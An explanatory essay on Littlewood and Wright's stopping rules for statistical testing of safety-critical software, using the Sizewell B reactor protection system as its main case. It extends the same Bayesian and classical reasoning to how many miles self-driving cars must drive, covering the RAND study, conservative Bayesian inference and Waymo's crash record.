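# Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules for safety testing, and what they imply for self-driving cars and AI

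## What problem were the stopping rules meant to solve?

A stopping rule for a safety test sets how long a system must work without failing before its testers may stop and accept it. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), Bev Littlewood and David Wright of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, devised such rules for software that people's lives depend on. They wanted to know how much more testing a system must pass if it fails during its test and engineers repair it. Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars, and it is also relevant to AI models and agents.

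### The reactor

The question arose from a real nuclear reactor whose primary protection system ran on software. That system has to shut the reactor down in an emergency and keep it safe afterwards, and one of the two authors took part in discussions about how to assess it. Licensing relied on qualitative arguments. Outside the licensing process, the utility company volunteered to show the regulator through statistical testing that the system met its design target.

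The target was a probability of failure on demand, or pfd, of 1 in 1,000. A demand is an occasion when the system must act correctly, here a set of sensor readings that require a shutdown. The pfd is the unknown chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. The target allowed one failure in 1,000 emergencies because the reactor had other defences behind the software, most notably a simple secondary system that used no software.

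Littlewood and Wright do not name the plant, but their description fits Sizewell B, a power station in eastern England. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) gives the same target for Sizewell B's protection system and mentions statistical testing after the licensing. Bishop and Povyakalo's *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020) reports a test there of 5,000 simulated demands. Bishop and Povyakalo say the regulator required the programme that included this test, whereas Littlewood and Wright call theirs voluntary. If the plant is the same, Littlewood and Wright's 1997 paper is probably more reliable on this point, since a participant wrote it close to the events.

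*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study-group report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, describes a disagreement over the evidence used to license Sizewell B's software. The assessors, including the regulator, had judged the software reliable enough from the quality of its development, analysis of the finished product and tests that did not mirror real use. Others thought that tests on demands statistically representative of real use would have justified greater confidence.

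### Counting demands

Software does not wear out. If a program fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood explains that probability still applies, because nobody knows when real use will next produce an input that triggers a fault.

The pfd therefore depends on how likely each kind of demand is in real use. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. For the reactor, they listed scenarios, such as a pipe break that drains coolant, and gave each one a probability. They then assigned probabilities to the details within each scenario, such as the size and location of the break. Operational testing means testing the system on demands drawn at random from this profile, and a simulator could draw these demands and feed the resulting sensor readings to the system.

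The arithmetic also requires demands to be independent, meaning that the result of one test does not affect the next. Littlewood and Wright considered this idealised but reasonable for a reactor, where real emergencies are far apart and the system restarts after each shutdown. The testers must also recognise every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo note that this is fairly easy here because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, still defines statistical testing by these conditions.

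A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, adds that the software must stay the same throughout, with no updates, and that the test conditions must match the intended use. The match must be exact because software contains so many sharp branching points that a slight change in the inputs can greatly change its behaviour.

Now suppose the pfd is *p*. The system handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were exactly 0.001, the system would still get through 1,000 demands without failure 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length proves little. It would get through 3,000 about 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the run must be long enough for this chance to fall to 1%:

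(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 4,603. A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most a 1% chance of passing a test of that length. The parties in the reactor case settled on 5,000 demands, slightly more than they needed. Littlewood and colleagues report that each simulated demand at Sizewell B took about five minutes, so 4,603 demands would take about 16 days of continuous running. A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many demands, about 46,000.

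The 99% is confidence in the classical sense. Classical statisticians treat the pfd as a fixed, unknown number, and the 99% describes their method. If many testers used the method, 99% of the upper bounds they computed would be above the true value. The method doesn't give a probability that this particular system's pfd is below 0.001.

A Bayesian statistician can state such a probability, but has to begin with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes about the pfd before the test. The test results turn the prior into a posterior, which expresses what the assessor should believe afterwards. Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior in their examples, treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* demands without failure, the posterior probability that the pfd is below 0.001 is then 1 − 0.999^(*n*+1), which reaches 99% at *n* = 4,602, one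 fewer than the classical calculation requires. The uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about carefully engineered software, since it implies that the software will fail on half of all demands on average. Its appeal is that it favours no particular value and gives nearly the same answer as the classical method.

### The same test again

Suppose the system fails partway through. This can easily happen to good software. The same formula gives the chance that a system of known quality passes the test, and hence how many attempts it would need on average if nobody ever repaired it:

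| True pfd | Chance of passing 4,603 demands | Average attempts until it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.01% | about 10,000 |

Software ten times better than the target fails the test more than a third of the time. Statistically, the testers could continue after a failure, because one failure in 6,636 demands also gives a 99% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of failure per demand. But neither the regulator nor the utility would accept a reactor protection system with a known fault. Engineers must find and remove the fault, and testing then resumes on a different program.

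The regulator proposed repeating the original test, unchanged, on the repaired system. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage that fault might do, so it seemed safest to treat the repaired system as entirely unknown. The regulator called this approach conservative because the system's earlier successes would not count. Three years after his paper with Wright, Littlewood also called it conservative to treat a repaired program as new, and in 2020 Bishop and Povyakalo still took it for granted that engineers would correct a failed system and test it again from scratch.

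Littlewood and Wright objected that this discards evidence against the system as well as evidence for it. If the program fails on the tenth demand, the engineers can fix the fault that caused the failure, but a failure so early suggests wider problems, perhaps that the program's makers worked badly or that it is too complex. Discarding the whole record makes the system look better than it should, because the failure counts against it far more than the nine successes count for it. They argued that even scrapping the system and building another would not make the failure entirely irrelevant. If the same team built the replacement, the first failure would count against the team, and it would also suggest that the task is hard.

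They also pointed out that a system allowed to retake the same test indefinitely will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody fixes anything. This is a serious concern for a system close to the limit, but the table shows that one whose pfd is twice the permitted value would need about 10,000 attempts, and no regulator would allow that many. The argument from early failure seems stronger, because it already applies to the first retest.

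Littlewood and Wright's rules make the length of each new test depend on the whole record so far, including failures. However, their model does not account for the possibility of a botched repair, which worried the regulator.

### Claims that testing cannot reach

Testing can show that a system meets a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Four years earlier, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had looked at targets far too strict to confirm by testing. The best known was the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 flight hours.

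Littlewood and colleagues trace the number to a sensible calculation. Commercial aircraft had about one accident per million flying hours, and regulators decided that failures of onboard systems should account for at most a tenth of that rate. An aircraft has about a hundred critical systems, so each may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

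To see what testing could say about such a claim, they counted hours instead of demands, assumed a constant failure rate and started from a prior meant to represent ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run without failure for any length of time has an even chance of doing so for that long again. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, a system must therefore first run for a billion hours without failure, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years of continuous flight. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of lasting another million hours is 0.1%.

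Nobody certifies an airliner from a position of ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their ignorance prior was unrealistic. They worked out what an assessor would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. The assessor had to put that chance at 45.8% before the test in one example and at 49.9% in another, so the test raised it only slightly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) says that in the airliner case, operation before certification "added almost nothing" to whatever one could already claim. He was defending a later study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that makes a similar argument about self-driving cars.

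The confidence therefore has to come from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several. One is the developer's record. If a method has produced an acceptable system *n* times out of *n*, an assessor who began with no view of the method should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next system falls short is still 1 in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure the resemblance.

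Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them side by side. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. An input that makes one version fail tends to be hard, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Mathematical proof is another option, but a proof may contain mistakes, and even a sound one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong about the world. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

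Prolonged debugging doesn't close the gap either. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Gradual improvement of a proven design also stalls eventually, because each change may add a fault as easily as remove one.

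Littlewood and Strigini thought that a good development record followed by a long failure-free test would support a stronger claim than either alone, but that the improvement would not be dramatic. They needed an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable software. Littlewood grants that the service records of recent civil aircraft had borne out the claims made for them before they flew. He contrasts these aircraft with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent. Littlewood and colleagues recount that the rocket failed when software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions that nobody had designed it for. Engineers lack a way to tell the two cases apart at certification.

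Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the rest of the system so that its safety doesn't depend on such a strong claim about the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which encouraged them to add separate backup systems. At Sizewell B, for example, the software had to achieve a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and the hard-wired secondary system 1 in 10,000. The software's target was modest enough to check with a few weeks of simulated emergencies, provided none ended in failure.

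## How do the rules work, and in what sense are they conservative?

Littlewood and Wright wanted testers and the regulator to be able to agree, at any moment, on how many more demands the system must handle without failure to pass. The testers calculate this number before they start, then run the system until it handles that many demands or fails. If it fails, engineers remove the fault, the testers calculate a new number from everything they have seen so far, and testing resumes. The cycle repeats until the system passes or its owners give up. A bad enough system may never pass, which Littlewood and Wright thought was right.

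### Why only the totals matter

A system with a pfd of *p* produces any particular sequence of *r* failures and *n* − *r* successes with probability *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*r*). The uniform prior gives every value of *p* the same weight, so the posterior has the same shape:

f(*p*) ∝ *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*r*)

This is a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *n* − *r* + 1. Each failure adds one to the first parameter, and each success adds one to the second. The order of failures and successes doesn't matter, so one failure in 6,635 demands supports the same conclusion whether it came on the 10th demand or the 6,000th.

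The testers can therefore draw up a table in advance of the total number of demands needed for each number of failures. After a failure, they look up the new total and subtract the demands they have already run, including the failed ones, to get the length of the next test.

This also helped with a practical difficulty at the reactor, where it was convenient to run the simulated emergencies in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. The first failure in a batch might not have come first in a random order, so the testers have to finish the whole test before counting failures. They can then use the same totals.

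### The bound-based rule

Suppose the requirement is 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The system needs 4,602 demands in total if it never fails, 6,635 if it fails once and 8,402 if it fails twice. The length of the second test depends on when the first failure came:

| First failure on demand | Further demands needed without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
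| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The remaining test is longer than the original if the first failure comes before demand 2,033, and shorter if it comes after. For example, if the first failure comes on demand 1,200, the system needs 5,435 more demands. If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has completed 3,700 of the 8,402 demands and needs another 4,702.

Littlewood and Wright disliked the shorter tests because they felt that a failed test is always bad news and should never lead to an easier one. Their more basic objection was that a regulator can't tell from a bound on the pfd how likely the system is to get through its working life. The remaining 1% of probability covers every pfd from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure. Littlewood and Wright expected people to treat the pfd as if it were exactly 1 in 1,000, and thought this dangerous.

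In Littlewood and Wright's model, systems that meet the same requirement with the same 99% confidence can differ in how likely they are to fail in future. A system that passes with no failures in 4,602 demands has an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000 without failure. The chance is 76% for a system that passes after one failure in 6,635 demands, and 60% for one that passes after nine failures in 18,778.

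### The prediction-based rule

Littlewood and Wright's alternative is to state the requirement as a prediction: the next *m* demands must all succeed with a given probability. The assessor doesn't know *p*, so they average (1 − *p*)^*m* over the posterior. After *n* demands without failure the posterior is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*m* (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

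After 4,602 demands without failure, the system has an even chance of handling another 4,603. Littlewood and Strigini have a corresponding result for hours of running. For 99% confidence that the system will handle the next *m* demands, the number of successful test demands, *n*, must be at least 99*m* − 1, or about 99 for each future demand. At that level, 4,602 successful demands cover only the next 46. That might be enough for a reactor that has one emergency a year, but covering the next 1,000 demands would take 98,999 successful demands.

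After one failure in *n* demands, the probability becomes *n*(*n* + 1) / ((*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* + 1)), and further failures lower it again. To compare the two rules, Littlewood and Wright chose requirements that all start with a test of 4,602 demands:

| Failures so far | Bound-based: pfd below 0.001 (99%) | Prediction-based: next 46 succeed (99%) | Prediction-based: next 1,000 succeed (82%) |
|---|---|---|---|
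| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 | 50,372 |

Under the prediction-based rule, even a system that fails on the last demand of its first test must then handle 4,627 more demands, or 5,079 if the requirement covers 1,000 future demands.

The chance that a single future demand fails is the mean of the posterior, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To hold this constant, the testers must keep *n* + 2 in proportion to *r* + 1, so one failure roughly doubles the total number of demands they must test and two failures roughly triple it.

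When the requirement covers more than one future demand, the assessor's uncertainty about the pfd also matters. A system whose pfd is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a 50% chance of handling ten demands in a row, whereas a system whose pfd is certainly one half has a chance of about 0.1%. For a given average pfd, uncertainty therefore raises the predicted chance of handling every demand. This effect weakens as evidence accumulates and the uncertainty shrinks, so the total must grow slightly faster than in proportion to *r* + 1. Littlewood and Wright prove that, apart from rounding to whole demands, each failure adds more to the total than the one before whenever the requirement covers at least two future demands.

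A last-minute failure makes the next test only slightly longer than the original. The increase is about half the number of future demands covered, which is 25 demands in the first example and 477 in the second. When a failure comes early, the rule departs much further from the regulator's plan to repeat the original test. After a failure on demand 10, the regulator would have asked for about 4,600 more demands, whereas the bound-based rule requires 6,625 and the prediction-based rule requires 9,219.

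### What "conservative" means here

Littlewood and Wright call a rule conservative if a failed test always leads to a longer one. Under the prediction-based rule, every later test is longer than the first, so the rule meets this definition when the first test fails. In places they also write that each test must be longer than the one before it, which isn't quite right. If the system fails on its first demand, the second test is 9,228 demands long, but if it then fails on the last of those, the third test is only 4,626 demands long.

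The definition concerns how the tests change after a failure, so a conservative rule can still start from a very weak requirement. For example, someone who wanted only 99% confidence that the system would handle the next two demands without failing could accept it after 197 successes.

The prediction-based rule does limit the chance that a system eventually passes by luck. Suppose a system's probability of failure on demand is exactly 1 in 1,000 and stays there despite repairs. If it can take the same 4,602-demand test up to three times, it has a 3% chance of passing. With up to three tests, that chance falls to 2.1% under the bound-based rule and 1.05% under the prediction-based rule for 46 future demands, barely more than the 1% chance of passing the first test.

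Tal, McCollin and Bendell encountered the same effect in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, with a scheme much like the bound-based rule. They used classical totals, each higher than Littlewood and Wright's, and let a system pass at any of several combinations of failures and demands. They designed one version so that a system exactly at the permitted limit would pass 5% of the time, but in their simulation of 100 test histories it passed 11% of the time.

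A Bayesian assessor who accepts the prior can ignore how many attempts the testers meant to allow, because the posterior doesn't depend on it. But a regulator may also care how often borderline systems pass, and that concern favours the prediction-based rule.

Tal and his co-authors, by contrast, regarded a repaired program as "a different product" and restarted its record from zero. They also recommended stopping to fix the software when too many failures occurred early in testing, so their method discards the early failures that Littlewood and Wright most wanted to keep.

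### Systems that run continuously

Some software, such as a controller, works all the time instead of waiting for demands. For these systems Littlewood and Wright count hours and assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate. They again start from a flat prior, this time over the failure rate. After *j* failures in *t* hours, the probability of a further *t*₀ hours without failure is (*t* / (*t* + *t*₀))^(*j*+1). To make this equal to 1 − α, the total test time must be

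*t* = *t*₀ × *q* / (1 − *q*), where *q* = (1 − α)^(1/(*j*+1))

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. With no failures, *t* is 99*t*₀, so 99% confidence in one year of failure-free operation requires 99 years of failure-free testing. Each failure adds about 99.5 years to the testing required.

### Repairs

All these calculations assume that a repair leaves the pfd unchanged, even though it removes a fault. Littlewood and Wright defend this seemingly harsh assumption by arguing that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the pfd. They cite data that E. N. Adams published in 1984, which suggest that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small.

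The defence is weaker than it looks because random testing, like debugging, tends to find the large faults first. The fault that ended the test was therefore probably larger than most, and removing it probably improved reliability by more than the rule allows for.

Even so, assuming no improvement is not always cautious. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that an assessor who is certain a new system is better than the one it replaces can still be too optimistic if they start from their beliefs about the old one.

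For example, suppose an assessor gives a program a 90% chance of having a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of having a pfd of 1 in 10. After 1,000 successful demands they can rule out the bad case, and their expected pfd is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a repair before those demands had improved the bad case to 1 in 1,000 and left the good case alone. The repair cannot have made the program worse, but it has made an obvious defect harder to detect. Because 1,000 successes no longer rule out the bad case, the expected pfd after them is higher, at about 1 in 7,200. So Littlewood and Wright were wrong to call their assumption the only safely conservative one.

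Littlewood and Wright also admit that their model leaves out the botched repairs that worried the regulator. A repair that fails to work is easy to model, and rerunning old tests would normally expose it, but a repair that introduces a new fault is much harder to model. Littlewood and Strigini had already concluded that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seemed to be running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

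The bound-based rule has a serious gap because it credits a repaired program with the original's successes. If the original program fails on demand 4,602, the repaired one needs only 2,033 successes to pass. If the repair has in effect created a new program, those successes justify 87% confidence that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000, starting from the uniform prior, rather than the 99% the rule gives.

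The prediction-based rule does much better. Every test after a repair is longer than the original test, so a repaired program that passes would meet the original requirement even if an assessor ignored everything before the last repair. The rule is therefore at least as strict as the regulator's proposal in every case, even after a botched repair. But this reassurance depends on the uniform prior being a reasonable starting point.

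### The uniform prior

Littlewood and Wright agreed that an assessor with real knowledge of the system should use that knowledge. They chose the uniform prior for their examples because people find it hard to express such knowledge as a probability distribution. They argued that someone who distrusts Bayesian methods might still accept the uniform prior as a rough description of their beliefs, because its bounds nearly match the classical ones. Anyone who also agrees that a prediction is the better way to state a requirement should prefer the prediction-based totals.

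The agreement with classical statistics covers only the bounds, because classical statistics has no equivalent theory of prediction to check the other totals against. The usual shortcut is to estimate the pfd from the test and treat the estimate as the true value. After a test without failures, the standard estimate is zero, so anyone using this shortcut would predict that the system will never fail. Littlewood and Wright were right to reject the shortcut, but its flaw doesn't show that their own predictions are cautious enough.

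In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) tested how much the predictions depend on the exact shape of the prior. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd: up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Among the many priors that match those three probabilities, they used the one that gives the worst prediction, an approach known as conservative Bayesian inference. With that prior, the system needs 46,861 demands without failure, instead of 4,602, to give the same 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failure.

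Salako and Muhammad's totals also lack the property that Littlewood and Wright valued. With one failure the total rises only to 52,320, so a system that fails on the last demand of its first test needs just 5,459 more demands, a shorter test than the first. When they move the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the totals are 40,440 with no failures and 62,567 with one, and a failure on the last demand again leads to a shorter test. If the boundary is higher than about 1 in 4,600, a system that fails once cannot meet the requirement, however long it then runs without another failure.

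## How many miles must a self-driving car drive to be shown safe?

For a self-driving car, every mile is a demand, and the worst failure is a death. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, which Strigini later defended, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive for their record alone to show that they were safe. They used the American road death rate in 2013 as the benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in total). Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. That was far too few miles to learn anything about how often they would kill someone.

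### The RAND calculation

The simplest case works like the reactor test. The chance that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers gets through *n* miles without a death falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million

Driving 275 million miles without a death gives 95% confidence, in the classical sense, that the car is no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

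Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate of cars that sometimes have fatal crashes. Estimating that rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

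To show that a car is better than human drivers, the distance depends on how much better it is. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's, it is

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring an equally dangerous car safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a safer car an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. Showing that a car with a death rate 20% below the human one is safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. At that death rate, about 99 people would die during the test.

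| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without failure to show the car is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure by driving, but deaths are not. The figure of 11 billion miles depends heavily on the assumed improvement. It rises to 215 billion for a 5% improvement and falls to about 1.1 billion for a car that halved the death rate, although the formula's approximation is rough in the last case because the test would involve only about six deaths.

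Kalra and Paddock also treated the rate for human drivers as exactly known and fixed, which makes their distances too short. That rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles since 1994, partly because cars had become better at protecting people in crashes.

### After a death

Suppose a car kills someone before reaching 275 million miles, and its makers want to continue testing. The totals below come from putting the human death rate and 95% confidence into the 1997 formulas, with the uniform prior. Neither Kalra and Paddock nor Littlewood and Wright published them. The prediction-based requirement is a 95% chance that the next 14.5 million miles will be free of deaths, chosen because it also takes 275 million miles to meet if there are no deaths.

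| Deaths so far | Bound-based total | Prediction-based total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 557 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 839 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 1,121 million |

If the first death comes at the end of the test, the car needs another 160 million miles under the bound-based rule and another 282 million under the prediction-based one. The prediction-based rule requires more than matching human drivers, who have only an 85% chance of covering 14.5 million miles without a death. A car known to meet the requirement exactly would have about a third of their death rate.

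These totals inherit the weaknesses of the uniform prior. They also treat deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people.

In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) proposed a release criterion for vehicles that works like the bound-based rule. They noted that the prediction-based rule could directly replace it and would be more conservative. They thought Littlewood and Wright's setting differed from theirs because software developers can often choose when to release a product and its bugs don't threaten lives, but neither was true of the reactor.

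They mainly studied how much testing a manufacturer should do when it gains from approval but loses from every accident. In the simplest version, with one round of testing left, a manufacturer that values approval as much as avoiding one accident should give up if it expects more than one accident in that round. Under the prediction-based rule, a car that kills one person in its first 50 million miles needs another 507 million. At the rate observed so far, it would kill about ten more people over that distance. A manufacturer that gave deaths significant weight would probably abandon the test long before the car could pass.

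### Counting evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues include this knowledge in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) by using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the worst-case approach that Salako and Muhammad later applied to the reactor totals.

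The assessor commits to two beliefs about the probability of a death per mile. The first, held with confidence θ, is that this probability is at or below an engineering target ε. The second is that no car's probability can be below some floor, because a tyre or an engine can always fail on a motorway. Support for the first belief might come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or checks on a simple backup that stops the car safely without machine learning.

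Many priors fit these two beliefs. If the car has had no deaths, the one that gives the least confidence that its death probability is at or below some limit *p* has only two points. It puts probability θ on ε, the worst value that still meets the target, and the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the limit is then

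θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. One who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, the method requires fewer miles than RAND's method only if the initial confidence is above about 50%.

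The reduction in miles is less impressive than it looks, because someone who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is no worse than they are. The 69 million miles only raise that figure to 95%, and someone who started just over 95% sure would need no road test. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence in such a car beforehand. Zhao and colleagues hope to justify it largely through the simple backup systems, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Even then, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the target, ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below ε the true value might be.

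A single death greatly increases the miles required. The worst prior now gives the good car the lowest death rate allowed, a floor that Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone so soon, so the death is strong evidence that the car isn't the good one. They don't give the total for the human death rate, but by their formula it is about 1.56 billion miles for the assessor who started at 90%, which is 22 times the original test and nearly three times the prediction-based total. The total also depends on the floor, which is hard to determine. With a floor of one death in 10^12 miles, it would be about 920 million miles.

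Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the worst bound does not give the worst prediction, and that confusing the two leads to optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad studied the prediction itself, for an assessor who has stated only how likely the software is to meet a single target. They found that after one failure, this assessor cannot guarantee the software any chance of future success, however long it then runs. In the worst case, any software that meets the target is perfect, so a failure shows that this software does not meet it. To guarantee some chance of success, the assessor needs evidence that even good software has some minimum chance of failing.

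Poor records can also make a cautious method too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger, and a coarse log may record only that it failed, not how. The missing detail makes no difference while the log shows no failures.

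In one of their examples, though, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain their confidence, while one who considers it needs about 10 trillion. The type matters because good software might almost never make the kind of error that occurred, even if it makes the other kind as often as the target allows. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, an assessor can stay cautious by doing the calculation for every possible mix of types and using the worst result.

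### New versions and new cities

All these totals assume that the car stays the same, but manufacturers keep updating their software. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a new version that an assessor believes, with some stated confidence, to be no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the assessor who started at 90%:

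| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With complete confidence, the old miles count in full, as they do when Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. Any doubt allows for a repair that makes the car less safe, which their model leaves out, and even 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. However, the formula covers only versions with clean records, so it doesn't give the miles a car must drive after a death and a repair.

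The assessor had direct grounds for being 90% confident in the old version, but their confidence in the new one comes only from the comparison between them. This is why the new version could need 170 million miles when the old one, with no earlier driving to draw on, needed 69 million. If the assessor has equally good direct grounds for trusting the new version, they can assess it from scratch.

More driving by the old version helps only up to a point. If the new version is worse, the old one may have been nearly perfect and the new one just short of acceptable. A very long clean record for the old version makes this more plausible, so the new version needs more miles.

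The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where the doubt is whether the roads are more dangerous.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven far enough to compare with RAND's distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its total through March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter. That is roughly nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. At that rate, the fleet would cover the 14.5 million miles of the prediction-based requirement in under four weeks.

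| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo has passed all of RAND's distances for injuries and crashes, including those needed to show a 20% improvement (161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes). The distances that assume no injuries or crashes no longer apply, because Waymo's cars have been in around 180 crashes with injuries, regardless of fault.

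The size of the improvement depends on the benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of city streets, adjusts for the districts where it drives most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. This benchmark is fairer than RAND's national average, which is much lower. Waymo's 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles would look only slightly better than RAND's 77 injuries, although one figure counts crashes and the other counts injuries.

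The record on deaths is incomplete. At its current pace, Waymo's fleet will have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but that distance meets RAND's requirement only if nobody died. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. If one of those crashes killed one person, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles. At about 200 million miles a year, the larger distances of 8.8 billion and 11 billion miles would take more than 40 and more than 50 years, respectively. The sharp fall in serious crashes is good but indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too.

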